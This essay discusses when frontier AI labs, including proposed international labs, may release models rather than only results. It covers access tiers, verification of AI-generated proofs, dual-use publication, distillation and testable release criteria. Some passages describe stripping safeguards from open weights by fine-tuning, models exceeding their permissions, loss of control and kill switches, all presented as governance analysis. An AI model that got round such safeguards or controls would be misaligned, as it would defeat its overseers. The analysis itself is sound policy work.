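# When a frontier AI lab may release its models and not only its results

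## What a lab can share, and where the idea of sharing only results came from

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models. The developer starts with a very large collection of adjustable numbers and runs a training procedure that changes them little by little until the model answers questions, writes software or does other tasks well. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, which are stored in an enormous file. Producing the file takes a great deal of computing power and skilled work, but copying it takes very little. Anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run the model. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, a further round of training that takes much less computing power and can teach the model new subjects or remove habits that its developer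 put in.

A lab can therefore easily run a frontier model in its own building and publish the proof or drug candidate it produces, without giving outsiders access to the model. This is results-only sharing. Proposals for an international lab, meaning a lab that several states own or oversee under an agreement, tend to make this the starting rule and allow the models to be released later, once someone has shown them to be safe. They give much less detail on what would count as showing that a model is safe, or who would have to show it.

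### Six things a lab can hand over

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to a model as a spectrum, from systems that only a company's own staff use, through access over the internet, to the unrestricted release of weights, data and code. A lab can also share its results and research methods without giving outsiders any access to the model.

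| What the lab shares | What outsiders gain | What the lab can still watch | What the lab can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | One finding, such as a proof or a drug candidate | Nothing beyond public use of the finding | Nothing; it can only issue a correction |
| Research methods | Knowledge of how to build or improve such a model | Nothing beyond what others publish | Nothing |
| Trusted access | Use of the hosted model, for vetted organisations or people | Requests and answers, and who is asking | Access, for one user or for all |
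| General hosted access | Use of the hosted model, for anyone who signs up | Requests and answers, with less certainty about who is asking | Access, for one user or for all |
| Weights for licensed holders | A copy to run and alter, within the terms of a licence | Whatever the holder reports or lets inspectors see | The legal right to the copy; the copy itself only if the holder complies |
| Open-weight release | A copy to run, alter and pass on, for anyone | Nothing reliable | Nothing |

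Outsiders generally gain more with each row of the table. The lab has strong power to undo its decision in the middle rows but none at the top or bottom, because a published result is as permanent as a published set of weights. If a lab publishes the recipe for a compound and then changes its mind, readers already have the recipe. Results come first in the table because they are narrow. Someone who reads a proof gets only that proof and cannot ask the model another question, so the lab, or the states behind it, chooses the questions. This is a real disadvantage for outsiders, and it grows with the usefulness of the model.

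A full description of how a lab trained a model helps a capable reader build another, which may lack the first model's safeguards (measures that reduce misuse or failure, such as filters, user checks and monitoring). Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a proposal for a single world lab, give a case in which safety research itself would have this effect. Suppose the lab, hoping to depend less on opaque models, learns how to get the same capability out of smaller ones. If it released the technique, others could apply it to the largest models and make them considerably stronger. They propose that the lab should vet its research before sharing it with other researchers, even those from its own member states.

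With hosted access, the model runs on the lab's computers, and users send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a user's access and discontinue the model. With trusted access, the lab also knows who is asking, so it can let a vetted biologist do things that it blocks for the public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have voluntarily committed to giving selected researchers this kind of access for safety work and independent evaluation, though Chatham House, the London policy institute, found it unclear in a 2024 essay how much such promises mean without regulation. With general hosted access, the lab doesn't vet users and has to guess their purposes largely from their requests.

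Even a host sees less of how its model is used than the list suggests. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) contrast controlled channels with open release, but note that a host has only a narrow view of what its customers do downstream. When a lab closes an account, the user also keeps every answer the model has already given. The lab regains control only over future use, which matters a great deal if testers find a dangerous capability in the second month, but less if someone already exploited it in the first.

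Giving weights to licensed holders is an awkward middle option between hosting and open release. A holder such as a member state's health ministry or a national laboratory can run the model offline, keep sensitive data on its own premises and adapt the model as it likes. The lab can write reporting duties, inspections and a return clause into the licence, but these depend on the holder keeping its promises, and the holder now has the technical levers that MAIAM lists. Each new holder also adds a place from which the weights can leak. Chatham House records this worry even about bodies that would only test models, because designing good evaluations may require the ability to copy a model, and copies could spread before anyone has tested it adequately.

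An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights. People often call such models open source, but most come without the training data and pipeline, so a recipient can run and change the model but not rebuild it. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, say the benefits include local use with private data, fine-tuning for languages that commercial developers neglect, and research on a model's internals that a hosted service does not permit. MAIAM describes the drawbacks: a recipient can retrain the model for a different purpose, combine it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to make it cheaper to run, build it into an agent with access to tools, and pass the result on. None of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

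Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release. It also cannot trace misuse back to its source, and its fixes reach only the users who choose to install them. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens the safeguards, so users can damage them unintentionally. Although the lab cannot regain control, the computing power and expertise needed to run and adapt the largest models limit who can use them, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

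This asymmetry gives a lab that is unsure about a model a reason to start with the forms of sharing it can withdraw. It does not determine how long the lab should limit itself to those forms, and a lab that never goes further withholds everything in the lower rows of the table from people who would have used it well.

### From the Island to MAGIC

The idea of keeping the models themselves inside a guarded international facility reached a wide audience in April 2023, when the Financial Times published Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic; he later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. A few weeks before the article appeared, he had signed an open letter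 calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

Hogarth argued that the strictness of regulation should follow the size of the risk, and he gave two examples from biology. Gain-of-function research on viruses faces strict international rules and occasional moratoria after laboratory accidents. New drugs go through clinical trials under a regulator. He thought that narrowly useful AI could be regulated like drugs, and that God-like AI should be regulated like gain-of-function research. This led him to a thought experiment he called the Island, in which researchers who want to build God-like AI work in an air-gapped facility, one with no connection to outside networks, under the best security people can devise. The law forbids all other attempts to build it. A company may sell the resulting AI "off-island" only when it is "provably safe".

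Hogarth set a rule for when models could leave the Island, but did not discuss what its researchers might publish in the meantime. His essay also gives a strong reason to doubt that any model would have left for some time, because on his view of the science in 2023, no lab could meet the exit condition. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and nuclear physics was advanced enough for them to show that this was almost impossible. Hogarth wrote that large language models were still "in a pre-scientific period", and that nobody could demonstrate likely outcomes in advance.

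Later that year, Andrea Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at the AI company Conjecture, took up the theme in an essay for TIME that cited Hogarth. *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* proposed a consortium called MAGIC, which would share its research breakthroughs with the outside world only "once proven demonstrably safe". Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis made the fuller proposal in their October 2023 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

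MAGIC was to have four features. It would be exclusive, so only it would be allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs, and would track and restrict specialised chips. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the ceiling would have to come down over time, because as algorithms improve, a developer needs less computing power for the same capability. MAGIC would also focus on safety. Its staff would begin with systems at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were "provably safe". If that worked, they would enlarge them slowly, and if it did not, they would stop.

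The third feature was security. The facility would stay off the internet, divide its scientists into compartments, check their backgrounds and bind them to secrecy on pain of imprisonment. It would also ban them from joining similar projects after they left. The last feature was collective support. A treaty, perhaps initiated by the United States and China, would found the consortium, and every other country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues favour broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research, so most member states would support a lab whose models their own scientists never saw.

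Sharing only results makes that bargain attractive to them. The paper proposes that MAGIC start with narrow systems for particular scientific tasks. The first outputs are expected to be breakthroughs like those already produced by AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and could include medical advances such as a cure for cancer. Giving such knowledge to one more country costs almost nothing, so every member can have it, which gives states a reason to join and to keep the moratorium. General-purpose systems would come later, if the narrow ones prove safe enough. Member states might then deploy those systems, and the paper calls for a fair division of the profits. It does not specify the form of deployment. A state could buy access to a hosted model or hold its own copy, and the lab would have far more control over a hosted model.

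Whenever something might be released, the paper by Hausenloy and colleagues requires a safety judgement, but it names no test for making that judgement and no body to apply one. The outputs of the narrow systems must be "verified to pose no safety risks". Research must be "thoroughly vetted". Work on general systems may begin if the earlier ones "are deemed to be sufficiently safe". In connection with the computing threshold, the paper mentions a monitoring agency that would ensure developers follow the best safety techniques. It also suggests that a separate auditing mechanism could complement MAGIC. Neither has the task of approving a release. The paper describes itself as one positive vision and sets aside political feasibility and the detail of legislation. It is a short proposal about who may build advanced AI, and it discusses release mainly as a benefit to distribute.

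### Three designs under one name

Both Hogarth and Miotti appealed to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and "CERN for AI" has since become the usual label for an international lab. The label is older than their essays. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, says in *CERN for AI* that it began using the label in 2018, when it started asking for large publicly owned research infrastructure. Since then people have used the label for institutions that would own different things and so could release different things.

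**A lab with a monopoly.** MAGIC is the clearest example. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) also brings all frontier training runs into one facility, and adds a separate agency to verify how countries use computing power. Chip imports would give the agency leverage, because only countries that agreed to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of hardware. The lab would release models under the supervision of this outside agency. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage argued for a related design on grounds of efficiency. He compared current AI development to a world in which one person must put up each building alone, without the time or the expertise, because law or mistrust prevents people from teaming up. He proposed merging the frontier efforts into one secure project, though he was not certain that this was the right plan. *Hassabis on the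 future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces an account of Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's appearance at Davos that January, quotes him as wanting an international equivalent of CERN for the final steps to AGI. It also quotes him as saying that a pause is no use unless the whole world agrees on at least some minimum standards.

In **a pooled lab among competitors**, several states combine money, hardware and staff while everyone else continues to develop AI separately. *Building CERN for AI*, a detailed 2025 proposal from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), estimates that such a lab would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The lab would start with the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, together with partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It would do basic research on reliability, turn promising approaches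 into cutting-edge systems, develop applications and work on hardware. It would protect its weights, but it is also meant to make Europe more competitive from its first day and to earn part of its income by licensing technology. Scientists have pressed for this kind of lab for years. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article on the news site Science|Business, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, board members of a European confederation of AI laboratories, complain that the Commission's current initiatives fall far short of it.

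Chatham House describes a testing or safety institute that would study other people's models. It could publish benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases, and it might arrange access that no single lab could obtain alone. According to the essay, such an institute would probably not control the most capable systems. It would depend on companies for information about their data and designs, which they have commercial reasons to keep secret, and it would learn of problems late.

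The decision to release a model is different for each. If a monopoly works as its designers intend, nobody outside has the capabilities of a model it keeps inside, so both the danger and the benefit of releasing it are at their largest. A pooled lab has rivals. When a rival already sells an equally capable model, withholding the lab's own does little to protect the public, and the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The pooled lab is also under constant pressure to release, because its members expect products and its budget depends on licences. A testing institute has no frontier model to release. It can inform the companies' decisions, but the companies still make them unless a law gives it more power.

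All of these invoke CERN, which works under a rule quite unlike Miotti's. Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines it to "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related research, bars it from military work, and requires that its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The article has no exception for findings that someone considers dangerous. A later article lets a member state withhold its own information if disclosure would harm its security, but does not excuse the laboratory from publishing. In an anniversary account, CERN credits this mandate with putting its researchers at the forefront of open science before the term existed.

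Hogarth wanted an intergovernmental body with no profit motive, as CERN is, and Miotti wanted that and the pooling of effort. Neither adopted CERN's duty to publish, which conflicts with MAGIC's compartments and secrecy agreements. CERN also releases its results and keeps its machine, but a particle accelerator can't be copied as a model can, so the states that wrote CERN's convention never had to decide when it might safely leave. Visiting physicists use it in Geneva under the authority of the Director-General, an arrangement close to trusted access. The states did want the know-how to spread, and Article II, which contains the duty to publish, also provides for exchanging scientists, disseminating information and training researchers. An AI lab that adopted Article II along with CERN's name would have to publish the technique for strengthening large models that Hausenloy and colleagues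 want vetted first.

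## Checking results before they leave the lab

A lab that shares only a model's results still needs to test those results, separately from any test of the model, because a proof may contain an error and a recipe for a new compound may help someone make a weapon. The lab can ask four questions about each result. Can outsiders verify it without the model? Could it help someone do something dangerous? Does it reveal how to build a stronger model? Would the published outputs let others copy the model's abilities? Verification comes first because a false result has no benefit to weigh against the other risks.

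### Proofs that anyone can check

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, running on an internal model that had been in training only since 28 August and that nobody outside OpenAI could use. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Astra was released to the public that same week, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

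Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes out a theorem and every step of its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule. The check works the same way whoever wrote the steps, so someone who distrusts OpenAI and has never used its model can download the proof file and run the check themselves. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" a proof's correctness.

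The remaining weak point is the statement of the theorem. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, so a file with no errors might still prove something slightly different. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but these are usually short. One of OpenAI's later papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for rigging. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof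 fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nobody will read all of them, but the kernel checks the proof, so people only need to read the statement and its definitions.

The 199-page paper was one of 722 that OpenAI released on 6 October, covering 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits them to the same internal model, which was still unreleased, and says the company was working to release it responsibly. In the summer, OpenAI had also published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* about five weeks before releasing Astra, the model behind those results.

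The October papers do worse on the first question than the Navier–Stokes proof. Only 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the repository's warning that some of the unformalised results "could have issues". Errors could also spread from one paper to another. The 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem (determining which equations have solutions in fractions) depends on two other new results from the same release.

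A lab could avoid much of this trouble by releasing certified proofs as results and labelling the rest as drafts. An announcement without a proof should not count as a result. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not yet published its Navier–Stokes proof when it first described the work, on a call with reporters. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* said the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but mathematicians had to wait until October to examine the solutions.

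The Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, shows how quickly such results can follow one another. The standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n for n data points. One of the October papers improved on that very slightly, the first improvement since the 1960s. On 24 November OpenAI proved that about n times the square root of log n operations are both sufficient and necessary in the standard linear-circuit model, where an algorithm may only add numbers and multiply them by constants. For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, but these formulas leave out constants that determine whether a real program runs faster. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that this proof also has a machine-checked Lean version, so a reader can trust it without knowing anything about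 the model that found it.

A certificate establishes that a theorem is true without explaining why. The October release covered 372 problems and included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson, at first found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. She and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, then spent most of a month on it with help from GPT-6 Astra. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that in November she lectured on the proof for three hours without reaching the last major part of the argument.

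The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent group of mathematicians, drew on more than 600 survey replies for its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group asks labs in this position to formalise proofs as far as possible and to identify clearly any they have not formalised. It also asks them to publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, and the time and cost for every result. Labs should explain how they chose the problems and report how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. OpenAI met some of these requests in October. By the count of Leech and colleagues, it had tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372, but it gave prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of them. It put the papers in its own GitHub repository, although the group had asked for a scholarly archive that no AI lab controls.

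### Drugs and materials

No program can certify a drug in this way, because whether a molecule cures a disease depends on what it does in a human body, which nobody has written down as axioms. Chemists have to make the molecule, test it on cells and animals, and then run clinical trials, which take years and often fail. The Lean file for the Navier–Stokes result likewise proves something about the equations, not about real fluids. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so OpenAI presents the breakdown as a limit on how well the equations model fluids.

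Outsiders can test a drug candidate or a material without the model if the lab publishes enough for them to make it, although the checking costs more and experts may disagree about the outcome. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its automated laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Because the X-ray data were public, other chemists, among them Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, could re-examine them, and they concluded that none of the materials was new. For claims like this, a results-only lab should publish the synthesis route and the raw measurements, and call the finding a candidate until another laboratory has reproduced it.

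### Dangerous help and the bird flu papers

A lab should hesitate to publish enough for others to repeat its work when that work is dangerous. Biologists argued about this in 2011, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

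The board changed its advice within four months. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers and public health officials, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They saw no quick way to set up a system for sharing the missing details only with the people who needed them. In late March, after considering revised manuscripts and new evidence, the board judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

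An AI lab that wants to publish findings without methods would face the same practical problem, so it should decide who may receive the withheld methods, and how, before it has a dangerous result. It should also expect informed people to disagree, as the board's vote on Fouchier's paper suggests. A finding without its method usually fails the first question, because outsiders cannot repeat the experiment to verify it.

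Withholding the method may also protect less than it did in 2011. OpenAI says it used its new model on the Millennium problems partly because it had heard a rumour that two of them had been solved. The rumour included no method, and OpenAI's belief that another team had solved Navier–Stokes turned out to be wrong, but the rumour still helped lead OpenAI to set thousands of agents to work. A published conclusion gives anyone with a capable model much better evidence than a rumour that a search is worth the money.

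Most mathematics passes this test easily, and Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. A fast method for factoring large numbers would be an exception, because it would break encryption that banks and governments use. A lab with such a method could show that it works by factoring numbers chosen by outsiders, and withhold the algorithm while engineers replaced the vulnerable systems.

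### Helping others build or copy the model

Results can also help someone build a more powerful model, which is why Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet its research. Papers about training are the obvious cases, but others are easier to overlook. The October release contains an algorithm for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work of training and running a neural network. The schoolbook method needs about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and the new one lowers the exponent to at most 9/4. Algorithms of this type have generally been too cumbersome to help with matrices of practical size, so publishing this one probably did little to speed up anyone's training run, but a screener would still have to ask an expert to find that out.

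Meeting the mathematicians' requests for openness could also help a lab's competitors. A prompt or a cost estimate reveals much less than a training recipe, but competitors can learn from it how to get more out of the models they have. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work says it divided the agents into groups, encouraged different approaches and then used Codex, its coding tool, to carry useful ideas between groups. Anyone running many agents could try that. A lab worried about such details could withhold them without weakening the proof, since the Lean check does not use them, but mathematicians would then learn less about how the lab got the result.

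Distillation means copying a model's abilities from its outputs. The copier sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. This can cost far less than developing the abilities independently. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*.

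Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington regards it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Their positions give the official a reason to stress copying and the other two a reason to play it down. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as standard practice.

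Sharing only results gives a copier much less than hosted access does, because the copier cannot choose the questions or request large numbers of additional answers. The risk rises if the lab publishes very large collections of outputs, or the step-by-step reasoning behind them, which can teach a second model how to approach a problem as well as what to answer. Willison (2026), commenting on the ten results of August, noted that OpenAI withheld the original reasoning and published a reconstruction that the model had written from it. The original would interest both historians of mathematics and competitors. Publishing a summary instead is a fair compromise for a lab concerned about distillation, as long as the proof is complete without it.

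### What outsiders lose

A closed model can damage trust even when its results are correct. For about a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked with Alpöge on a related approach, using Anthropic's models. Scientific American reports that on 15 August they proved a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the pair's method. OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public. It acknowledges that the two were first to solve their version of the Euler problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

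However, OpenAI says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI holds the training data and the records of the model's work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider problem that researchers may no longer feel safe using a frontier lab's tools for unpublished work. An international lab would face the same distrust if scientists sent it their unsolved problems. It could reduce that distrust by keeping dated records of who proposed each problem and what data the model had been given, and by letting an independent auditor read them.

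Scientists also lose the chance to study the model. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers need more than outputs to reproduce results and test safety claims. Ai2, a non-profit that develops open models, gives examples from its Olmo family. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo's weights and training data to study demographic bias in clinical uses. Another group used the training data and partly trained versions of the model to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models look better than they are. Ai2 has an interest in the conclusion, but the examples support it, because nobody could have done this work from published answers alone. The studies also needed more than most releases would provide, since hosted access gives no training data and open-weight releases usually come without it.

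Scientists outside the lab also lose control over what the model works on. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2009, while scientists without connections to Anthropic had to wait for the paper. The Advisory Group asks labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that the wider community cannot use. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso 2026), a summary in Spanish, reports the group's call for fair access so that science does not split into ranks. An international lab might spread this control among its member states, but everyone else would still depend on their choices.

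In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields medalists objecting to how AI companies are treating mathematics. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians can interpret AI proofs together after the fact, as they have absorbed earlier results too big for any one person, such as the classification of finite simple groups. The work on the Unique Games proof partly supports Nguyen, since Moshkovitz and her colleagues made real progress with a weaker public model and without the one that wrote the proof. Aaronson rejects the idea that companies should leave open problems alone, arguing that anyone may try to solve them and that users of ordinary subscriptions will soon be able to.

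A lab has three other replies. It could run problems submitted by outside scientists and let an independent committee choose among them, much as observatories allot telescope time. It could pay for efforts to understand its results. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences, though the Advisory Group wants existing non-profits, rather than the labs, to decide who gets such money. The lab can also argue that a delay of a few months does science little harm when the alternative is to release a model whose dangers nobody has measured. That argument is a good one when the model has been in training for eight days, as OpenAI's had been when it found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September.

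The case for releasing only results gets weaker with time. Outside scientists could help determine whether the model is dangerous, but they cannot do so from its published proofs. A mathematician can establish that all 372 solutions are correct without learning what the model would do if someone asked it to design a virus. If the lab never lets anyone else examine the model, only its own staff will be able to judge whether it is ready for release.

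## Turning "understood well enough" into claims that can be tested

A rule that a model may be released once people understand it well enough can't guide a decision until someone says how much understanding is enough. Advocates of international control over advanced AI have proposed at least three standards, which would require different things of a lab.

### What the proposals demand

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's models to be "provably safe" before the lab makes them any more capable. A proof needs a precise statement to prove, but their paper doesn't give one or specify the harms a model must not cause, the people who will use it or the tools it will have. They also concede that they lack substantial evidence for the safer kinds of model they hope MAGIC will build, and that systems with clear limits are only a theoretical possibility. If "provably safe" is read literally, the lab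 might never get past its starting point. The requirement can also be read more loosely, because they expect the lab, if it stops, to wait for "new evidence and breakthroughs", and evidence could include tests as well as theorems. But they also point out that some abilities of current models were discovered only after millions of people had used them, and a small staff testing each model in a sealed building, as they propose, might miss such abilities.

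The philosopher William MacAskill proposes definitions that are closer to testable in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which he describes as work in progress. It ends with a draft treaty in plain English. Under the treaty, a model is "safe" if its developers have tested it extensively "in order to minimise the risk of loss of control" and it cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as developing new bioweapons. It is "secure" if nobody can steal it, even through a state cyberattack, and nobody can "realistically" alter it into an unsafe model.

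The wording on loss of control requires only effort, so a lab could satisfy it by testing a great deal and then releasing the model whatever the tests found. The wording on rogue actors doesn't specify how much help is too much, and even a chemistry textbook helps a poisoner a little. The definition of "secure" is the most demanding. MacAskill lists releasing a model's weights among the members' major decisions, so he expects the question to come up. But because anyone can fine-tune public weights, members who took his definition seriously could publish only a model that resists such changes, or one so limited that no change would make it dangerous.

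The best-known standard comes from a statement that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with retired officials, religious leaders and actors. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and strong public support. Because the ban covers development, a lab would have to meet the standard before it had a superintelligent model to release.

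Neither condition has a numerical threshold. In a US poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, and a poll about waiting doesn't establish how many people, in which countries, would have to approve a particular model. Scientific consensus is easier to measure, and researchers were far from it when a large number were last surveyed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

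Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence, and they say what might justify lifting it. States could require that alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, has a years-long record of reliably solving its problems, and that experts agree its methods would work on a superintelligent system. They could also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. The track record is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can examine it, but it may take a very long time to build. Scher and colleagues prepare for a halt of decades.

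### Four claims

Each of these standards combines questions that a lab would have to investigate in different ways. A lab that wants to release a model should be able to defend four claims: it knows the upper limit of the model's capabilities, it can predict how the model will behave, its safeguards work for the proposed form of release, and it can detect and reverse a mistake. The table states each claim in a form that could be proven false. The numbers are only illustrative.

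| Claim | A version someone could test | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab knows the most the model can do | Expert testers with every available tool cannot get the model to complete any task on a list of dangerous ones | An outside team gets it to complete one |
| The lab can predict how the model will behave | In ordinary use the model will exceed its permissions in fewer than one task in 100,000 | Logs show a higher rate, or misconduct of a kind nobody forecast |
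| The safeguards hold for this form of release | Twenty specialists with the same access as users find no reliable way round the safeguards in a month | They find one, or a user removes the safeguards by fine-tuning |
| The lab can detect and reverse a mistake | Staff notice a staged misuse within a day and cut off access within an hour | Staff miss it, or copies exist that they cannot reach |

Knowing how the model works inside would help with all four claims, but a lab doesn't always need it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did for patients. But models, unlike aspirin, change from year to year, and people try to manipulate them into causing harm. A lab that relies only on observed behaviour therefore needs to be much more careful than those doctors were about the conditions in which it made its observations.

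A strong result on one claim can reduce the need for another. If a model is too weak to help with a bioweapon even when experts try to get the most out of it, the lab has little need for a filter for such requests. As models become more capable, the lab can no longer make that argument and has to rely more on its safeguards and its predictions of behaviour. Even if some doubt remains, release may still be reasonable when the lab can watch what happens and withdraw the model.

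An open-weight release removes that last option, along with the protection of any filter on the lab's own servers. The decision then depends almost entirely on what the model could do after other people have modified it. A lab can therefore have a good case for hosting a model but none for publishing its weights.

MacAskill's definitions cover dangerous abilities, loss of control and tampering, but not recovery from a mistake. His wider plan does include a means of recovery, by giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the project's data centres. He intends the switches to prevent the United States from seizing the project, but they would also shut down a hosted model.

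### How a safety case fits together

Engineers in dangerous industries already defend claims like these with safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the makers and operators of military aircraft, offshore platforms, cars and medical systems later adopted it.

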